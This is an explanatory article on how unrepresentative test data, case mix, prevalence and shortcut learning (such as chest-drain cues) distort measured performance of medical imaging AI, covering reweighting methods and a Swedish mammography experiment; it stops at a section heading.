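# How unrepresentative test data and shortcut learning distort the measured performance of medical imaging AI

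## What external validation is meant to show

Medical imaging AI is software that estimates from images of the body, such as X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and photographs of the retina, whether a disease is present. Most current systems are deep neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network on many images with known diagnoses, changing those numbers until its output agrees with the diagnoses. Before a hospital relies on the software, its doctors need to know how often it will be right on their own patients. The usual evidence is external validation, a test of the finished model on images from somewhere other than where it was developed. A good result can still mislead, because the test images may come from patients unlike the hospital's, and the model may reach correct answers using a feature of the images that is not a sign of the disease.

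### From image to decision

A typical model takes in an image and outputs a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for images that look more like disease. To turn the score into a decision, the developer or the clinic chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and the model flags every image that scores above it. Local practice determines what happens to a flagged patient. For example, a radiologist may read the patient's scan ahead of the queue, or the clinic may call them back for a second scan.

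Checking the AI's flags requires an independent way to establish who is really ill, called the reference standard. In breast screening, it might be a biopsy (examining a tissue sample) for women whom the radiologists recalled, and several years without a cancer diagnosis for the rest. Chest X-ray research often uses a weaker standard. The labels in several large public collections come from software that searches radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that such software labelled as pneumonia although the radiologist had written that nothing on the film suggested it. Expert opinion is not a firm standard either. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which seven expert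 radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people and the reference standard shows that 50 of them have the disease. The prevalence, the share of tested people who are ill, is 5%. If the model flags 45 of the 50, its sensitivity is 90%. If it leaves 855 of the 950 healthy people unflagged and falsely flags the other 95, its specificity is also 90%. A higher threshold for flagging would falsely flag fewer healthy people but miss more ill ones, so sensitivity and specificity mean little unless the threshold is known.

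Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which statisticians also call the c-statistic), a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the diseased patient scores higher in five of the six pairings of a diseased patient with a healthy person, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five scores would not change the AUROC, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model would now flag nobody. Rafferty and Rajan similarly criticise heavy reliance on the AUROC because it does not show the balance of missed cases and false alarms at the threshold a clinic would use.

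### Internal and external validation

A model nearly always does well on its own training data, because training picks up accidents of the sample along with real patterns, a problem called overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) measured how large the effect can be in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients from a trial of 20,207 injured patients and built simple models to predict death within 28 days from 14 variables, ten of which were random noise. A model built on all the records had an AUROC of 0.815. With small samples, the AUROC measured on a model's own training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

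Validation tests a model on people whose data were not used to train it. In internal validation, those data come from the same source as the training data, typically a random portion of the images set aside before training starts. This deals with overfitting but leaves a larger problem. The test images still come from the same scanners, referring doctors and labelling method as the training images, so a model fitted to the peculiarities of one hospital keeps its high score. External validation uses data from another source, such as a different hospital, a different country or a later period. Mansmann and Ön (2025) write in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* that internal validation checks for reproducibility and overfitting, while external validation checks whether the model carries over to new patients and benefits them.

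There is good reason to expect a model's score to change at a new site. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at the other centres. The same models told malignant from benign tumours better at the cancer centres (AUROC 0.90 to 0.95) than elsewhere (0.85 to 0.93). The centres differed in case mix, the blend of severities, subtypes and look-alike conditions among their patients, and perhaps also in how clinicians took the measurements.

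Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* that deep learning models for medical images tend to perform worse on adequate external data than on internal data, often by a wide margin. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) also found large drops when they trained seven network designs on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested them on the other three.

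The 2012 systematic review *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research* ranks external validation, or testing on new subjects, as the most rigorous way to assess a model. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) observed in *Targeted validation* that researchers often regard external validation as a gold standard of credibility. Some journals refuse to publish a new model without it, a rule that Collins and colleagues call outdated. They argue that a team that needs an external test to publish may settle for whatever outside data are available, even if the sample is too small or comes from the wrong patients, and the result can then mislead.

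### "Validation" to engineers and to clinicians

The word "validation" causes confusion because clinicians use it to mean testing the finished product, while machine-learning engineers use it to mean tuning. Engineers usually train a model on one portion of the data, compare versions of it on a second portion, which they call validation data, and keep the best one. They then measure that version on test data, which, as Suresh and Guttag (2019) stress in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, nobody should use earlier.

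Kim and colleagues read 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images and found that "validation" meant tuning alone in 118 of them (58.7%), testing alone in 74 (36.8%) and both in 9 (4.5%). Usage was no more consistent in medical journals than in other journals. Developers keep the version of a model that scores best on the tuning data, so that score tends to be too favourable, and readers who mistake it for a test result will overrate the model.

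Regulators use "validation" in its clinical sense and tie it to a product's purpose. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency takes validation to mean confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use. In April 2026, when the FDA had yet to finalise the guidance, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, head of the agency's device centre, wanted developers to validate AI in the population that will use it. The word has the same clinical sense in "external validation", where a finished model is scored on a test set that was not used to tune it.

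### Evaluation bias and shortcuts

Suresh and Guttag identify six sources of harm in machine learning. One is evaluation bias, which occurs when the evaluation data do not represent the target population. Their example is commercial face-analysis software that performed much worse on dark-skinned women. These women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark and 4.4% in another, so a product could fail badly on them with little effect on its overall score. Suresh and Guttag also count ill-chosen measures as evaluation bias, such as a single average that hides poor performance on a subgroup.

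For medical imaging, a narrower definition of evaluation bias is more useful. Evaluation bias here is the error in a measured score caused by test data that do not represent the target population. The target population is the patients, scanners and clinical setting for which the developers intend the model. A test set is representative if it matches a named target population in every respect that affects the model's performance.

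A shortcut is a fault in the model, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. Their example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned position instead of shape. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training images equally well, as would one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on more images like those used in training cannot show which rule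 it follows.

Hospital images contain many cues that a model can use as shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that could almost perfectly identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. It made reasonably good predictions by combining this information with the pneumonia rate at each hospital, but it did surprisingly badly at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

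Van Calster and colleagues report a similar case in hip fractures. A network reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a random held-out set of 5,970 X-rays. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on patient details such as age, gender and recent falls, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the original score apparently came from these patient and hospital details, and little from the fracture itself.

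In medicine, it is safer to define a shortcut as a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the sign of disease the model is meant to find. Geirhos and colleagues instead identify a shortcut by its failure on different data, which can miss shortcuts that work at more than one hospital. As they note, a model carries over to new data if the features it relies on are still present there. Hospitals share equipment and routines, so such a feature can accompany a disease from one hospital to the next. An external test exposes the shortcut only if the feature is missing from the outside data or no longer goes together with the disease there.

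### What one external score can mean

A model's score on an external test set depends on how closely the set resembles the target population and on whether the model relies on signs of disease. These two factors can vary independently.

| Test set | Model relies on | What the score looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | Signs of disease | Close to the performance the hospital will get |
| Representative | A shortcut | Equally good, and correct as an average, for as long as shortcut and disease go together at the target hospital |
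| Unrepresentative | Signs of disease | Too high if the test cases are unusually plain, too low if they are unusually subtle |
| Unrepresentative | A shortcut | High if the test images share the shortcut, poor if they lack it; no guide to the target hospital in either case |

In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. Rafferty and Rajan list chest drains among the devices that models may learn to associate with a diagnosis. If most pneumothorax patients at the target hospital already have a drain when they are X-rayed, a model that merely detects drains would score well on a representative sample but miss the untreated patients, whom doctors most need to find. If the developers instead define the target population as people without a drain, the old test set is no longer representative,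 and a test on patients without drains would expose the shortcut. Whether a representative test exposes a shortcut can therefore depend on how precisely the developers describe the intended use.

A fall in the score is just as ambiguous. Van Calster and colleagues cite an external test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 in their development data and 0.64 in the new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the latter figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall occurred because the test patients were more alike and therefore harder to tell apart. Those models did not read images, but an imaging model's score can fall for the same reason even if the model has not used a shortcut.

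External test data come from a different source than the data used to build a model, but they don't always represent the patients it will be used on, and representative data need not be external. Sperrin and colleagues illustrate this with T-MACS, a model that estimates whether emergency patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. If a Manchester hospital wants to use such a model built on its own data, careful internal validation there may be the best evidence available, and results from other hospitals add little. A London hospital that wants the same model needs a new test on London patients. Researchers have also externally validated T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand, but those results offer little evidence about British hospitals. Similarly, a model trained on images from Stanford Hospital passes an external test if it does well on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays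 from a Boston hospital. But intensive-care patients are over-represented in MIMIC-CXR, so the result may not hold for people whom a family doctor sends for a routine chest X-ray.

The intended use also determines which outside data are relevant. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, imagine a model built on adults in Manchester hospitals. Extending it to every hospital in the UK is a question of generalisability, because the new population includes the old one. Moving it to primary care is a question of transportability, because those patients form a separate population. One external dataset will rarely be enough to assess both.

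Sperrin and colleagues conclude that external validation may be unnecessary when the development data are plentiful and already match the target population, provided the developers correct for overfitting. The argument is sound for estimating average performance, though they concede that some gap in time always remains because hospitals use a model after it is tested. The argument is weaker for guarding against shortcuts in images. A conventional risk model uses inputs a doctor can inspect, such as age or blood pressure, whereas a network finds its own features among the pixels. Held-out images from the same hospital come from the same scanners and show the same metal tokens as the training images, so a model that depends on these cues can pass the test. Testing on data from a hospital chosen to be different may reveal this dependence, even if the data poorly match the patients the model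 will serve.

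## How an unrepresentative test set changes a measured score

A test set score is an average over the people in the set. If the mix of people differs from the clinic's, the score changes even though the model's output for each image stays the same. The resulting error sometimes makes a model look worse than it is.

### Case mix

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds 95% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones. A hospital's test set contains 100 cancers, 80 of them advanced. The model finds 76 of the advanced cancers and 12 of the 20 early ones, so its measured sensitivity is 88%. At a screening clinic, only 30 of every 100 cancers are advanced. The same model would find an average of 28.5 advanced cancers and 42 early ones there, a sensitivity of 70.5%.

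The evaluation bias is 17.5 percentage points, which is the gap in the share of advanced cancers (80% versus 30%) multiplied by the gap in the model's sensitivity (95% versus 60%). If either gap were zero, there would be no bias, so a test set doesn't need to match the clinic on features that don't affect the model's performance. A Swedish experiment on mammograms deliberately produced shifts of this kind.

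Measured specificity also depends on which healthy people are in the test set. Suppose a model correctly leaves 95% of people with clear lungs unflagged, but only 70% of healthy people with old scars. If 5% of the healthy people in the test set have scars, the measured specificity is about 94%. At a clinic where 40% of healthy people have scars, the specificity is 85%.

This problem is older than medical imaging AI. In 1978 the physicians Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can appear more accurate than it is if researchers evaluate it on too narrow a range of ill and healthy patients. They gave two examples of tests that had seemed promising at first and then disappointed: the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a protein that some tumours release, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, a blood test for bacterial infection.

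Researchers came to call this spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because they regard such variation between groups of patients as inherent in testing. Most diseases come in degrees, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the line between ill and healthy, so its score depends on how many such people a study includes. In two of their simulations, a fifth of the population had the disease. When people's true values clustered around a single average, many were near the line, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the ill and the healthy formed two separate clusters, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

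Two clusters can appear when researchers collect cases and controls separately, for example cases from a hospital and controls from the community. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the cases in such a case-control study tend to be the sickest patients, which inflates sensitivity, and the controls the healthiest people, which inflates specificity. They cite a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 diagnostic test studies, in which case-control designs overstated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited one group of patients and then established who was ill.

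That threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among ill people divided by the odds among healthy people. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 81, and one with 84% for both has a ratio of about 28. A threefold exaggeration can therefore make the second test look like the first. The difference of six percentage points is smaller than "threefold" suggests, but it is enough to change a hospital's decision.

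Selection can also be less obvious. Pavlou and colleagues report that emergency doctors using ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg had 70% sensitivity and 89% specificity in a study that recruited every eligible patient in turn. Studies that did not recruit this way reported 100% sensitivity and 92% to 100% specificity, possibly because they left out complex patients and ambiguous results.

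According to the same review, developers still typically use case-control data for the first tests of imaging AI because such data are convenient and make it easier to establish a reference standard. These data divide people cleanly into diseased and healthy, and they tend to lack the similar-looking conditions that cause false positives in a real clinic.

### Test sets that are harder than the clinic

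The same arithmetic can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose developers want to compare the two invented models above with radiologists on difficult images, so they test one only on early cancers and the other only on healthy people with scars. The first model's measured sensitivity is then 60%, compared with 70.5% at the screening clinic, and the second model's measured specificity is 70%, compared with 85%.

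A test set can also be too hard in one respect and too easy in another. Usher-Smith and colleagues consider a diabetes test designed to screen people without symptoms. If family doctors first try it on patients who have symptoms or risk factors, more of the healthy patients will be close to the diagnostic threshold and more of the ill ones will be well past it. This will make the test's specificity look worse than it would in screening and its sensitivity look better. In their simulation, each measure varied by about 30% as the disease went from rare to common.

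The effect is smaller in real data. In a review of 23 meta-analyses cited in the same paper, about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. If that rate held over a 20-point gap in prevalence, evaluating a model on referred hospital patients would understate its specificity in a low-risk population by 2% to 10%. Evaluation on hospital patients can therefore overestimate the number of false alarms in screening and underestimate the number of missed cases.

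### Prevalence

Many test sets are enriched, which means that they contain a larger share of diseased people than the target population. If the added cases are typical of the clinic's cases, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged person is really ill, does not:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

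A hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is tested on 1,000 people. At 50% prevalence, it flags 450 of the 500 ill people and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 90% of its flags are right. At 1% prevalence, it flags 9 of the 10 ill people and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8%, are right.

For this reason, a case-control test set does not directly give a predictive value. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* points out that the cases and controls in such studies come from a source population of unknown size, so the probability of disease after a positive result cannot be calculated. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) uses the AUROC as its main measure and leaves precision (another name for positive predictive value) out of its comparisons, because prevalence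 differed between its test sets.

A clinic can put its own prevalence into the formula, but this corrects only part of the error. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a doctor wants to test patients with coughs and colds for bacterial infection, which 10% of them have. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. These figures give a patient with a positive result a 78% chance of infection. Another study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lower that chance to 50%. Both calculations use the same prevalence, so the whole difference comes from who was in the study.

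The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when prevalence changes. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, question this with a simple model of a marker, such as a gene variant, that predicts a later disease. In their example, 10.9% of the original population and 17.6% of the new one develop the disease. The marker's positive predictive value is 30% in the original population and 40% in the new one. Keeping the original sensitivity and specificity and updating only the prevalence gives an estimate of 42.9% for the new population, which is too high but much closer than the original 30%. The causes of the disease are more common in the new population, which raises prevalence and also lowers specificity from 80.4% to 78.2%.

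### How the AUROC mixes groups

The AUROC compares one case with one control, so the number of each does not affect it. It does depend on which cases meet which controls. Suppose the images come from several groups, such as different makes of scanner. The overall AUROC is then a weighted average, which *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out for two groups of patients:

AUROC = the sum, over every pair of groups i and j, of p(i) × q(j) × A(i, j)

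Here p(i) is the share of cases from group i, q(j) is the share of controls from group j, and A(i, j) is the probability that a random case from group i scores higher than a random control from group j, with ties counting as half.

Suppose that a clinic has scanners from two makers, A and B. The invented model has an AUROC of 0.80 on the images from either maker alone. However, it gives higher scores to all images from maker B, by about as much as disease raises a score. A case from B therefore outscores a control from A 95% of the time, while a case from A outscores a control from B only half the time. If each maker supplies half the cases and half the controls, the four kinds of pairing are equally common and the AUROC is (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.50) / 4, or 0.76. Other test sets give very different results for the same model:

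| Test set | Cases from maker B | Controls from maker B | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the clinic | 50% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Cases mostly from B, controls mostly from A | 80% | 20% | 0.88 |
| Cases mostly from A, controls mostly from B | 20% | 80% | 0.61 |
| Cases only from B, controls only from A | 100% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Cases only from A, controls only from B | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

A test set can easily end up in the second row if, for example, its cases come from a cancer centre that uses mostly one make of scanner and its controls come from a screening programme that uses mostly the other.

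A model can perform well within every group and still perform poorly overall. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that separates cases from controls perfectly within every group but otherwise ranks people almost entirely by group. Its overall AUROC is 0.75 with two equally large groups and 0.67 with three. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes the same general point about inconsistent rankings between groups. A group can also be a single patient, as in *MIRTO* (2026), a protocol for testing software that outlines abnormalities in brain MRI, which treats each patient's scan as a group of small volume elements. The software may rank these elements well within every brain and still have a poor pooled AUROC if its scores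 are higher in some patients than in others.

The mix of cases in a test set can also determine which of two methods looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared scores that predict when an image classifier will make a mistake, using photographs corrupted in 15 ways. In one half of the data, 14 comparisons had a consistent winner. In the other half, they could guarantee that the same winner would stay ahead under any mix of corruptions in only 10 of these comparisons. In one other, some mix reversed the order by at least 0.05, and the remaining three were unresolved.

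One remedy is to calculate the AUROC within each group and average the results. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) does this across patient cohorts, because a pooled AUROC could reward a model for telling apart cohorts with different rates of treatment success. It also excludes cohorts with fewer than 30 case-control pairs, since an AUROC from so few is unstable. However, Movahhedrad and colleagues note that such an average omits comparisons between groups, so it suits only settings where people are ranked within each group. A clinic that applies one threshold to images from both makers needs the pooled AUROC for images in the clinic's own proportions, which is 0.76 in the example rather than 0.80.

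### A shortcut that the external hospital shares

The distortions so far arise even if the model relies on signs of disease. A shortcut that is also present at the outside hospital adds another distortion. The collapsed-lung model that merely detects chest drains can illustrate this with invented numbers. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain when they are X-rayed, and 10% of controls have one for another reason, such as fluid around the lung.

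A random case outscores a random control if the case has a drain and the control does not, which happens in 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of pairs. In another 26% of pairs, both or neither have a drain, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. The AUROC of any model that detects only one feature is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of cases and the share of controls that have the feature.

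| Where the model is tested | Cases with a drain | Controls with a drain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home hospital | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| External hospital | 75% | 10% | 0.825 |
| Patients whom nobody has diagnosed yet | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |

In undiagnosed patients, the model does no better than chance and finds 5% of collapsed lungs, yet its score falls by only 0.025 in the external test. The drop is small because the two hospitals treat their patients similarly, but it would lead most readers to conclude that the model carries over well. Testing at a third and a fourth hospital with the same routines would mislead them in the same way.

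Adding some undiagnosed patients to the test set does not necessarily reveal the model's reliance on drains either. If a fifth of the external hospital's cases were undiagnosed, 61% of all its cases would have a drain and the AUROC would still be about 0.76. The reliance becomes clear only if the researchers score the undiagnosed cases separately. Researchers can also look for such reliance by shuffling the pixels of the images, which destroys the anatomy, and checking how much of the score remains.

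### Reweighting a score to the target population

A team that knows how its test set differs from the clinic can sometimes correct the score without collecting new diagnoses. In the cancer example, advanced cancers make up 80% of the test set's cancers and 30% of the clinic's, so each advanced cancer gets a weight of 30/80, or 0.375. Each early cancer gets a weight of 70/20, or 3.5. The 76 advanced and 12 early cancers the model found then count as 28.5 and 42, for a total of 70.5 out of 100. The model's true sensitivity at the clinic is therefore 70.5%.

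Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, give a general version of this method. They call a variable a "prediction error modifier" if a given model's average error varies with it, as it does with cancer stage in the example. If such variables are distributed differently in the source population (which supplied the test data) and the target population, a score from the source is unlikely to hold in the target. This is true even if patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of disease in both populations.

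Their method needs recorded features and diagnoses for the source patients, but only the features for a sample of target patients. It has three steps:

1. Pool the two samples and fit a model that estimates, from a person's features, the probability that the person belongs to the target sample.
2. Give each source patient a weight equal to the odds of belonging to the target sample, which is the probability of belonging to the target divided by the probability of belonging to the source.
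3. Multiply each source patient's prediction error by the weight, add up the results and divide by the number of target patients.

The weighting method was tested on simulated data in which outcomes became harder to predict as a variable X rose, and people with high X were more likely to belong to the target population. The mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, averaged 22.5 in the source data, but the true figure for the target population was 45.8, about twice as large. The weighted estimate also averaged 45.8. The method worked just as well for a prediction model with the wrong mathematical form, whose source error was 34.5 and whose true and weighted target errors were both 66.3.

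The result assumes that people with the same recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. It also assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target population could also appear in the source data. In the cancer example, the 20 early cancers carry 70% of the total weight, so the corrected figure is far less certain than a sample of 100 would normally give. If the test set had no early cancers, overlap would fail and reweighting could not correct the score.

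### Why an unrecorded shortcut defeats reweighting

The chest drain model shows how reweighting can fail. Suppose 20% of patients have a collapsed lung at both the external hospital and a clinic for undiagnosed patients. If the records contain only age and sex, and drains are equally common at every age and in both sexes, the corrected AUROC is still 0.825, while the true AUROC at the clinic is 0.50.

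Recording which patients have a drain would only partly correct the score. At the external hospital, 65% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 6.5% of those without one. At the clinic, the figure is 20% for both groups, because having a drain there is unrelated to having an undiagnosed collapse. Patients with the same drain status therefore have different chances of disease in the two places, which violates the assumption about outcomes. Reweighting the external hospital's patients so that 5% have a drain, as at the clinic, gives an AUROC of 0.66, still well above 0.50.

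The team would need to record whether doctors had already diagnosed each patient when the X-ray was taken. If the external hospital supplied some undiagnosed cases, the team could then weight them in the right proportion. If it supplied none, overlap would fail because there would be no such cases to weight. With image models, the features that matter may be ones nobody thought to record.

Checking the assumption about outcomes requires diagnoses from the target population. When these are missing, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, calculate how far the estimate would move if the assumption were wrong. For a yes-or-no outcome, they multiply each patient's odds of the outcome by the same factor, e^η. The assumption holds at η = 0, and values further from zero represent larger violations. The researchers choose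 a range of η that would produce a believable prevalence in the target population.

They applied the method to patients who had heart surgery. The source sample was 430 patients who had declined to join a randomised trial. Half were used to build a model of death within ten years, and half to test it. The target sample was 337 patients who had surgery within the trial. Among the source patients, 18.6% died within ten years, and they let the target figure range from half to twice that. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), then ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Giving every source patient the same 18.6% risk would score about 0.15. The model could therefore be useful or poor in the trial patients, depending on an assumption about their death rate that the available data could not settle.

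A range like this reflects the uncertainty better than a single corrected figure, but it does not cover every kind of failure. In the drain example, the chance of a collapsed lung falls from 65% to 20% for patients with a drain and rises from 6.5% to 20% for those without. A single factor that moves everyone's odds in the same direction cannot represent these opposite changes.

### When doctors test only some patients

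Reweighting also assumes that the source diagnoses are complete, but they often are not, because doctors order a biopsy or laboratory test only for patients who worry them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines a correction for it with the correction for a different target population. Each source patient with a test result gets one weight based on how closely they resemble the target patients, as before, and a second based on how rarely doctors test such patients. If doctors test one in four patients of a certain kind, each tested patient counts for four in the second weight. The method also uses a separate model that predicts the error from the patient's features, which makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the weights.

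They tested the method on patient records, without images, from more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three hospitals with different patients. In one experiment they simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals, while correcting for only one of the two problems could give misleading estimates. Its typical estimation error was among the lowest, though at one hospital the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

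Another experiment used real laboratory results. For a blood marker of heart strain, the source hospital's uncorrected error score was well below the study's estimate of the error at two of the three hospitals, so it made the model look better. This supports correcting the score but does not prove that the study's correction was right, because the untested patients' true results remained unknown.

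The method assumes that doctors' decisions to test depend only on recorded information. That assumption fails if doctors respond to signs of severity that nobody wrote down. In simulations, every method, including this one, became more biased as the influence of such a hidden factor grew. The same happened when the relationship between features and outcomes changed in the target population, as it does with a shortcut like the chest drain.

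### Estimating performance without any diagnoses

Some methods estimate accuracy using only the model's outputs on the new hospital's images. A classifier's highest score for an image can serve as its confidence. If the average confidence is 90%, and the confidence is accurate, about 90% of the answers should be right. Modern networks are usually overconfident, so developers first adjust the confidence on labelled data from the original source until it matches the accuracy there, then apply the same adjustment to the confidence on the new images.

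Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* with a tool called MOVAL. Earlier methods made the same adjustment for every class, but networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so MOVAL adjusts each class separately. It also estimates measures other than accuracy. They tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings, including skin photographs from seven collections that had not supplied training data, and MRI scans of the heart, prostate and brain from scanners or hospitals new to the model.

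For the three classification tasks, two of which used everyday photographs, the estimate of accuracy was off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Estimates of the measures that matter most to a clinic were much further off, with average errors of 8.1 points for AUROC, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision. The sensitivity error is nearly as large as the case-mix bias in the cancer example, so a clinic could not use such an estimate to determine whether that bias was present.

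MOVAL is designed for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner or protocol. The MOVAL paper advises users to make sure the patients come from similar regions and demographic groups with comparable patterns of disease, and that both places define the labels the same way. These conditions exclude many of the differences that make a test set unrepresentative. The paper also states that no method of this kind can offer a guarantee under arbitrary changes.

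When a model relies on a shared shortcut, its average confidence can overestimate its accuracy at a new site. Suppose the developers adjust the drain model's confidence using the external hospital's labelled images. On those images, the model is then 65% confident when a drain is present and 93.5% confident when it is not, and its accuracy is 87%. At the clinic for undiagnosed patients, only 5% have a drain, so the average confidence rises to 92%, but the true accuracy is 77% and the model misses 95% of the collapsed lungs. For severe changes, Li and colleagues recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample from the new site. In this example, the sample would need enough undiagnosed cases to show that the model misses them.

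## Experiments that distort the test set on purpose

The chest-drain and scanner examples use invented numbers. To measure such effects in real images, researchers can take a large representative collection, choose unrepresentative test sets from it on purpose, and compare the model's results. The model, the images and the diagnoses stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the selection.

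### The VAI.B study

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, did this with breast screening exams from three Swedish regions. The study is called VAI.B after the platform that supplied the data, "validation for AI in breast imaging".

The researchers used two sets of exams. The first was a case-control set from 2008 to 2019, with 7,790 exams from women with breast cancer and 38,509 from healthy women picked at random for each calendar year. The second was a consecutive cohort of every screening exam in 2017, of which 867 preceded a cancer diagnosis and 40,022 did not. An exam counted as a cancer case if the national register recorded a diagnosis within 36 months.

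Three commercial AI systems (Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and Therapixel MammoScreen) scored the exams. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which it would detect as many cancers as the two radiologists who had originally read each exam. They then set a threshold the same way on a distorted selection and applied it to the representative data. The researchers therefore used the distorted sets both to measure the AUROC and to set thresholds. A hospital may also set a threshold before it starts using a product.

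The researchers measured the cancer detection rate (cancers found per 1,000 exams) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy women flagged). The table gives the relative change in each compared with a properly set threshold, as a range across the three systems. For example, a 10% increase would take a detection rate from 5.0 to 5.5.

| Data used to set the threshold | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
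|---|---|---|
| Cancers from early years, controls from late years | −2.7% to +1.1% | −13.3% to +5.9% |
| Cancers from late years, controls from early years | +17.3% to +19.2% | +86.9% to +130% |
| Cancers in women over 55, controls aged 55 or under | −0.2% to +3.8% | −0.2% to +18.8% |
| Cancers in women aged 55 or under, controls over 55 | +15.5% to +26.8% | +95% to +159.5% |
| Low-density breasts only | +1.1% to +6.9% | +4% to +35.7% |
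| High-density breasts only | +8.3% to +15.8% | +44.3% to +80.4% |
| Invasive cancers only | +7.9% to +9.3% | +38.2% to +41.8% |
| In situ cancers only (not yet invasive) | −4.4% to +2.5% | −8.9% to +11.6% |
| Cancers on GE scanners, controls on Philips | +11.6% to +20.3% | +59.1% to +137% |
| Cancers on Philips scanners, controls on GE | −18.4% to −3.8% | −59.8% to −8.1% |
| GE images only, threshold then applied to Philips images | +10.6% to +33.4% | +62.9% to +442% |
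| Philips images only, threshold then applied to GE images | −32.5% to −13.1% | −78.2% to −39.2% |

### Year, age, density and cancer type

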